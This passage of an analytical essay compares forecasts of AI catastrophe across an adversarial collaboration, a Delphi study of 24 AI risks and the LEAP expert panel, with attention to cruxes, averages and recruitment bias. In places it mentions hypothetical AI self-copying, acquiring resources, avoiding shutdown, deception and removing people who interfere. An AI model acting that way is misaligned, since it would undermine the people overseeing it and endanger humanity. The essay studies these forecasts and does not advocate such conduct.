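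We can judge this number by comparing it with the best possible score. If Alice could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, her estimate would go to 100% or 0%, and the formula would give 0.217. Her crux scores about 2% of that, which would still have put it among the better cruxes for the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The second change is 30 times as large in percentage points, and their formula reduces that difference, but the second change still scores about nine times as high as the first.

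### The crux that was expected to close the gap

To find out which cruxes would bring the groups together, Rosenberg and colleagues compared each of the 11 sceptics with each of the 11 concerned participants. The leading crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organisation would conclude that the most advanced AI models can do three things: plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of this question were together the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next crux was best for only seven.

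The report works through the numbers for a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux happens | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake's view will hardly change. If METR doesn't find them by the deadline, Yael will become less worried and they will disagree less. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two probabilities for the crux into one, 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Weighting the two future gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. The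 report gives 21.48 because it calculates a 5.35% fall in disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then reduces the original gap by the same percentage.

Learning the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months was expected to close about 1 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the groups. Even this small convergence depends on the probability assigned to the crux. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that the crux is less likely.

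Some cruxes were likely to drive the two groups further apart. One was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would say they had halved their estimate of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to say this. If they don't, the concerned participants will become more worried and the sceptics' estimates will stay the same.

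A sceptic could not have expected to change their estimate much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The small scores therefore partly reflect how sure the sceptics were to begin with, and don't show that they would ignore evidence. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

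### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, they surveyed everyone on whether AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the sceptics' a 30% chance.

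| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. Adding up the three periods, instead of subtracting the last row from 100%, gives even closer totals of 39% and about 40%.

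Much of the disagreement concerns timing. The concerned participants thought that humanity would face most of the danger within about 75 years and would probably be safe if it survived that period. The sceptics thought the danger was spread over centuries. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

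The sceptics expected such a long delay because they thought the last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They also thought robots might improve more slowly than software, and that an AI without capable robots would struggle to control physical resources. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely was also higher, at 20.4% compared with 4% for the concerned group.

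The survey counts both extinction and survival with severely reduced well-being as catastrophes, so two people could both answer 35% while one is thinking of extinction and the other of a long period of unhappiness. The two groups divided their probability between these outcomes very differently. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that people would misuse AI in a way that severely reduced well-being.

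The two groups also disagreed when the question allowed for some survivors. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median forecast was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. They describe these forecasts as closer than the ones for existential catastrophe. The ratio is much smaller, at 32 to 1 instead of more than 150 to 1, but the gap in percentage points is larger.

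### Four explanations for the disagreement

Critics of the tournament had suggested that participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. This study makes that a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement. At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side, and their summaries of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't.

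Different expectations about the next few years explain only a little of why the two groups disagree. No single crux removed more than a small part of the typical disagreement, and several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require safety tests. But participants didn't say what they would think if several cruxes happened together, so a combination could change their views more than the separate scores suggest.

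The evidence that the groups had different long-term expectations is stronger, since they gave such different dates for AI's rise to power. They also disagreed about what goals AI would have. The concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal might benefit from taking resources and removing people who could interfere. The sceptics replied that this was possible but nobody had shown it was likely. They said an AI might instead be indifferent to people or have learned human values from its training data.

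These arguments often ended in a disagreement about how to reason. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, so they multiplied the probabilities and got a small number, while the concerned participants thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". If each of five necessary steps has a 50% chance, default-success reasoning gives a 3% chance of extinction and default-failure reasoning gives 97%. Learning more about AI could change the 50%, but it might not help forecasters decide which list of steps to start with.

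Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will soon be killed off, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues observed this difference throughout the discussions but didn't measure it.

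The groups also trusted different people. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than follow their peers.

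### Objections to the study

With only 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose a smaller sample to get more time from each participant. That is reasonable for understanding arguments but less so for ranking cruxes, and they accept that many of the cruxes aren't reliably better than others. They also found large differences within each group, so "concerned" and "skeptical" may each cover several distinct views.

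The organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the medians of 20% and 0.12% don't show what AI experts or superforecasters in general believe. The sceptics had also all been through the tournament and still put the risk below 1%. Anyone whom months of argument had persuaded to go higher was ineligible, so the study may have selected people who were unusually hard to persuade. One could reply that a study of disagreement requires people who disagree, and that these sceptics were at least willing to spend another 80 hours on the subject.

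Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also objected to the wording. One thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction and found the focus on extinction misleading. The same reader asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers who really served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Another reader thought one criterion for the METR crux was much harder to meet than the others, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it.

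Even a precisely worded crux can mean different things to different people. When asked to suppose that METR finds the three abilities, a concerned forecaster may picture an AI escaping from a powerful government, while a skeptical one may picture a model that barely passes a test. Their answers would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues say that better wording can reduce this problem but not remove it.

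A more serious difficulty is that participants may not know how they would react. The organisers asked twice about a crux in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour's, which is lower than their estimate without the crux. Individual answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would often make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started to take notice. The crux scores depend on these predictions, so a difference of a few percent between two cruxes shouldn't count for much.

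As of December 2026, a full tally of the cruxes isn't possible. Most are about whether something will happen by 2030, so they can't resolve negatively until then. Others depend on evidence from 2030, such as the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk in that year. The METR crux could resolve positively sooner, but only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities. A report of an AI model copying itself or breaking into a computer wouldn't be enough. If no evaluator reaches that conclusion by the end of 2030, the crux will resolve negatively, and the concerned group's median forecast in that case was still 22.78%.

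## What have the expert panels of 2025 and 2026 found?

Since the adversarial collaboration, two larger panels have estimated the risk from AI, and their estimates differ widely. In a Delphi study of 272 experts, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance that one type of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two studies defined a catastrophe very differently and summarised their answers in different ways. Neither number shows how much the experts agreed.

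### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the Delphi study from September to November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 types of risk from an existing catalogue, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts estimated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

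For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI, and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or reached the top of one of eight other scales, such as a global democratic collapse on the scale for democracy.

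In the first round, in September, experts recorded private estimates and could add their reasons. In October, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and other experts' anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. In November, they saw the results of the second round and could revise again. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. By comparison, about half of the experts in the 2022 tournament dropped out.

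In the later rounds, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time on a long survey. In a classic Delphi study, experts can save work by moving their answers towards the middle, but here they could keep an unusual answer by doing nothing. That probably reduced herding, though some answers may have stayed the same only because the experts didn't reconsider them.

Experts also saw an AI-written summary of the comments, with the original comments below it. Saeri and colleagues say they checked the AI-written material. Still, a summary gives the whole panel a common source, so if it left out a good argument, everyone who read only the summary would miss it. At least one expert replied directly to a summary. They quoted its statement that some experts think AI has no true goals, then explained why this didn't make AI safe.

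These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks that experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
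| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, an AI with bad goals or an accident. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, they still put five above 10% and none below 5%.

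MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, lists the count of 18 as its first finding. But Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient reference level, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below that level. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count could easily have been slightly different.

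### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion rank equally on the severity scale, though few people would think them equally bad. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for most people. Another thought AI-assisted scams had already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate total $100 billion over five years, but only when added up across a very large number of separate crimes.

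A third expert asked whether the survey meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would occur without it. The difference is large for harms like fraud, which would cost a great deal even without AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, and that the levels may not be equivalent across the scales.

The 21.5% is therefore the chance of reaching the top level in at least one of the ten ways. The chance that dangerous capabilities will kill a million people can't be higher than that and could be much lower, but the study didn't collect separate estimates of it.

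### Why the 24 probabilities can't be added up

The probabilities of the different risks can't be added to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the same catastrophe can count under several risks. The five probabilities in the table add up to 89.9%, and 18 risks with at least a 10% chance each would add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose a company releases a model without proper testing because it is racing a competitor, no regulator stops it, and someone uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills two million people. An expert could count those deaths under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

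If the five risks in the table were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) = 63%

The five risks aren't independent, since one event can belong to several categories and one failure can cause another. The five estimates are therefore consistent with any chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.5% to 89.9%. The low end applies if every catastrophe from the other four risks also involves dangerous capabilities, and the high end applies if no two risks ever cause a catastrophe together.

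Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. They could have asked every expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe from any cause. Without that question, readers can't get an overall risk estimate from the study. Even the range of 21.5% to 89.9% combines answers from different sets of experts.

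### How much the Delphi experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues used a formal test of consensus when experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to a risk, or how responsible they were for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on the median (the report's supplement says 50%). The study had no such test for severity, because each expert gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating.

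That was a reasonable choice, but it leaves the most quoted numbers without a measure of agreement. Saeri and colleagues say that experts' severity judgments differed most for catastrophic outcomes. The risks with more disagreement included dangerous capabilities (which had the highest average), concentration of power, and AI pursuing its own goals. None of these has a historical record that experts could start from.

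The 95% interval gives an estimate of how much the experts disagreed. For an average of n answers, it extends about 1.96 × s/√n on each side, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. For dangerous capabilities, the average is 21.5% and the interval extends about 4.75 percentage points on each side. If between 90 and 120 of the 120 experts who said they knew about this risk answered, s is about 23 to 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, the answers must be lopsided, with many experts well below 21.5% and a smaller number far above it. The median is probably lower than the average, perhaps by a lot.

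The experts also had different priorities. Each listed the three risks that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Dangerous capabilities appeared on 21.6%.

Neither the report nor its supplement gives figures for how far the answers moved between rounds. Sackman made much the same complaint about Delphi studies in 1974, and unfortunately it still applies to one this large. The researchers have published their data, so someone may be able to calculate the movement.

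In the supplement, some experts explain why they changed or kept their answers. After reading other people's comments, one came to think that severe harms could begin with companies cutting corners on safety, and revised their estimates for competition between developers. Another raised their rating of schools from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable and gave several reasons. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

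By their own account, the two who moved were learning from arguments rather than following the group. But the researchers chose these comments partly because they were clear and concrete, and someone who had simply moved towards the tallest bar in the histogram would be unlikely to write a paragraph about it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched LEAP in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

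The institute surveys the panel roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and members explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

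LEAP members answer each survey on their own and can compare their forecasts with other people's after the institute reports the results. There is no discussion stage or second round, so LEAP isn't a Delphi study, and answers to a new question are private first estimates. When the institute repeats a question, members may already know how the panel first answered it. Even on a new question, a member who has followed the results for a year will have a fair idea of how worried the others are.

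Murphy and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between forecasters. For a quantity such as the share of working hours in which Americans use AI, each expert gives a median and the two quartiles. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pool the distributions. The variance of the pooled distribution then has two parts:

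total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 225, of which 56% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 44% from their disagreement.

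Across all of LEAP's questions of this kind, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Disagreement can account for more of the variation at later dates. In forecasts of working hours, its share was about 35% for 2025 and 47% for 2030.

These percentages don't carry over to AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the variance of the outcome under that forecast is p(1 − p). Suppose half of a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 10%. The two halves disagree by a factor of 100, yet the same calculation would attribute only about 5% of the total variance to disagreement. For rare events, looking at the forecasts themselves is much better.

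### Forecasts of large and small AI disasters

LEAP's Wave 9 survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament used the same threshold, so the table includes its final medians from 2022.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
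| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about progress scenarios in the first LEAP survey, and later corrected how it had presented the answers, including in *Introducing LEAP*. In Wave 9, the institute instead told members which scenario to assume.

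In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 or by 2100 was about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. For 2030, the ratio was more than twelve. Both worried and unworried forecasters said that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% with slow progress.

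Experts also expect large benefits from rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which included forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that no one can currently eradicate. Someone who thinks rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe might still want it for these benefits.

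Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%, while the median member of the public gave it 35%.

This agreement suggests that the older dispute may be about how likely a serious AI disaster is to be followed by a far deadlier one. The experts gave a 2% chance to a catastrophe by 2050 and a 62% chance to the smaller event. Dividing the first by the second suggests that they expected about one in 31 futures with a serious AI disaster to include one that kills a tenth of humanity. If the superforecasters still held their group's 2022 estimate of 0.73%, the same calculation would give about one in 96. Dividing medians is crude, and the second ratio is hypothetical because the institute's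 written summary gives no superforecaster medians for AI catastrophe. But the panel's explanations also support this reading, since some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

### Why the Delphi numbers are so much higher

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3%, even though both forecasts run to 2030. The time span does matter when people compare the Delphi figure with forecasts for 2100, because LEAP's own estimate rises to 5% by then. Even so, the Delphi experts gave a higher probability by 2030 than LEAP's experts gave by 2100.

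Experts' estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. LEAP shows this most clearly because the same panel answered questions about two thresholds for the same date. The experts' median probability was 62% for an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and 2% for one that kills a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people). The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or one of several harms that don't involve death or money.

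Comparing the Delphi figure with LEAP's smaller disaster partly removes the effect of the threshold. LEAP's experts thought that if this disaster happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%). LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths instead of a million, has the same financial threshold and can come from any kind of AI. On deaths and money alone, it should be more likely than a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, but the Delphi figure is higher than this 16%.

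One reason may be that LEAP reports medians while the Delphi study reports averages, which a few high answers can raise considerably. The Delphi answers were skewed enough for this to matter. The Delphi panel may also have been more worried to begin with, since its members chose which risks to assess and many had volunteered for a study of AI risk.

The two panels may also have added up losses differently. LEAP asked about an event, while some Delphi experts counted many small losses together. The difference matters a lot for cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Even assuming slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If annual losses never fall below the 2026 figure, they will total more than $125 billion over five years. An expert who adds up these losses and blames AI for most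 of them will think a $100 billion catastrophe is almost certain, but one who looks for a single attack of that size may think it unlikely.

The studies differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes. Saeri and colleagues write that their results were broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That standard is loose, since 2% and 20% would meet it, and the one forecast they cite in support uses yet another threshold (a thousand deaths or $200 billion).

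### Have experts and superforecasters converged?

LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was less than half as likely as the tournament's AI specialists had in 2022. These were different people, so the gap doesn't show that experts have become less worried and moved towards the superforecasters. The tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists, while LEAP's panel includes economists and many policy specialists. If 30 specialists with a median of 12% joined a panel of 40 economists who had always said 2%, the median of the new panel would be 2%, although nobody had changed their mind.

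Murphy and colleagues did find that the different kinds of expert on LEAP gave similar forecasts, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. But their comparison covered the first three surveys, which were mostly about AI's progress and use. People who agree about those things can still disagree about catastrophe, as the tournament showed.

The experts' 5% doesn't by itself show that the two groups have converged, because convergence also depends on the superforecasters' forecast. In 2022, the specialists' median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. That ratio is unchanged if LEAP's superforecasters now say about 0.9%, but it has fallen to 2.3 if they say 2.13%, as the tournament's superforecasters did.

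It is also unclear whether experts have become less worried about the next few years. The estimate for 2030 fell only from 0.35% in the tournament to 0.3% in LEAP, even though the tournament's forecast covered about eight years and LEAP's about four and a half. Spread evenly over those periods, the risk per year rose from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points. The estimates fell substantially only for later decades.

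LEAP provides better evidence of convergence, though on a different question, because it asked the same people twice. In summer 2025, its members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

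| Average expected impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

Both groups raised their expectations of AI, and the gap between them roughly halved because the superforecasters raised theirs more. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which isn't visible in the averages. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one point in each case.

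The superforecasters may have been responding to AI's progress over those months. They could also have seen the first results, in which the experts expected more than they did, and moved towards the experts' answers. The institute could test the second explanation by withholding the results of some questions from a randomly chosen part of the panel and then asking everyone again. If the gap narrowed just as much among people who hadn't seen the results, herding towards the published answers couldn't be the main cause.

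The two groups had also come to similar views about when AI would match human workers. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts, although that question used a different definition.

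The two groups may still disagree about catastrophe, because a technology can transform society without killing a tenth of humanity. But if LEAP's superforecasters still think a catastrophe is much less likely than the experts do, an expectation of slower progress is no longer a good explanation. The institute plans to repeat more of its questions from LEAP's second year onwards. If it asked the same members about AI catastrophe again and published both groups' medians, readers could see whether the groups are converging on the risk as well.

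## How much do recruitment and question wording shape the estimates?

Private first estimates keep experts from copying each other, but the experts' errors will still be correlated if the organisers invite mostly people who are worried about AI or give everyone the same misleading starting figure. The known effects of recruitment and question wording vary widely in size. LEAP's results barely changed when its organisers corrected for imbalances in their panel, whereas the median estimate of extinction risk among members of the public fell by a factor of 750,000 when the tournament's organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

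### Who joined the panels

To find experts for the 2022 tournament, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts assessed their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The 80 experts they chose included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general.

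About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had also spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

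People who go to the same meetups tend to share reading and arguments, which makes their estimates less independent. Attendance doesn't make someone's estimate wrong, since they may go because they have already thought hard about AI risk. A member of the institute's team accepted that recruitment had probably affected the results for biological risks. They expected the tournament's specialists to be more worried than people at an ordinary conference on global health security.

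When a community makes up nearly half of a panel, a small change in its share can have a large effect on the median. Suppose everyone in the community says 10% and everyone else says 1%. If the community's share rises from 42% to 51%, the median jumps from 1% to 10%, while the average rises only from 4.8% to 5.6%. Real opinions are less neatly divided, but organisers could easily check for this effect by publishing separate medians for people inside and outside the community. The tournament's working paper usefully separated specialists in each risk from the other experts, but that divides people by subject rather than by community.

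A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested another selection effect. Superforecasters are used to giving up their evenings for forecasting tournaments, but most academics would find this strange. The experts who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The reader proposed adding a third group, made up of academics in unrelated fields. If they also gave high estimates, willingness to join might explain more of the gap between experts and superforecasters than expertise does. This explanation is speculative, but the test would be fairly cheap to run.

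According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Open Philanthropy's staff and people in the effective altruism movement referred the concerned group's experts to the organisers of the 2023 collaboration. Because the group had links to the same community, its estimates shouldn't count as 11 independent opinions.

Saeri and colleagues recruited the 272 experts for their Delphi study in four ways. They invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or after a nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, apparently came through the form and the networks, and nobody knows how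 many people saw those calls but did not respond.

To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Jobs at AI research labs counted, but university posts had to focus on governance or risk. A machine learning professor who had never written about AI risk because they thought it was a waste of time would probably have been ineligible.

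The Delphi experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. This kept out uninformed guesses, but people often study a risk because it worries them. Suppose 30 people on a panel of 100 study deception by AI and give it a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other 70 would have said 5%. The published average would be 30% instead of 12.5%. The 30 specialists may well be right, but readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from their knowledge and how much from their earlier worry.

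Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both self-nomination and self-rated expertise could have made their panel more worried. As a partial check, they asked every expert to choose three top concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by severity, so who answers may matter for some risks, although the two questions also differed. The tournament handled this better by having everyone estimate all the main risks, whatever their field, so readers could compare the specialists with everyone else.

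### Sampling from a list

LEAP came closest to sampling from a defined population. Murphy and colleagues sought the kinds of people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, including highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Where a list of candidates was long, they chose from it at random. For example, they identified 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and invited five randomly chosen researchers from each where there were enough.

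The organisers also let invitees recommend others, which brought in another 172 invitees. Recommendations usually make a panel less varied, because people tend to know others who think as they do. To counter this, the organisers asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a method other researchers could easily copy.

Random invitations don't produce a random panel, because people can decline. About 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 people on LEAP's lists had completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Respondents to the first survey were twice as likely as invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and less than half as likely to work at a leading AI lab (8% against 18%).

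| Panel | Experts | How they joined | Known features of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 80 | Outreach and advertising, then screening | 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 (concerned group) | 11 | Mostly referrals | Chosen for their high estimates |
| Delphi study, 2025 | 272 | Invitations, nominations, self-nomination and networks | 79% from Europe or North America; 68% men |
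| LEAP, from 2025 | 339 | Invitations from lists, partly random, plus referrals | 28% of first-survey respondents had ties to effective altruism |

The 42% and 28% aren't comparable. Murphy and colleagues deliberately defined "ties" broadly, counting anyone who received funding from the movement or worked on AI safety, even if they had never been to a meetup.

They then corrected for who had responded by giving some people's answers more weight than others':

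weight = group's share of the people invited / group's share of the people who responded

People with ties to effective altruism get a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else gets 86/72, or about 1.19. If those with ties gave an average risk of 10% and the others gave 2%, the weights would lower the panel's average from 4.2% to 3.1%. Murphy and colleagues used raking, which repeats this kind of adjustment for age, experience, employer and other characteristics until the panel roughly matches the invited group on all of them.

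The weights did not meaningfully change the main results of LEAP's first three surveys. This is good evidence that recruitment did not greatly distort those results, but it may not extend to forecasts of catastrophe, because someone's social circle may affect those forecasts much more than their forecast of electricity consumption. The best check would be to publish LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe with and without the weights, and separately for people with and without ties to effective altruism.

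Weights also can't correct for differences within a group between people who join a survey and people who don't. If the economists who joined LEAP take AI more seriously than those who ignored the invitation, giving more weight to the ones who joined won't remove that bias. A short survey of the people who didn't join, perhaps with a single question and a generous payment, would reveal more about the difference than reweighting would.

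### How superforecasters might be too calm

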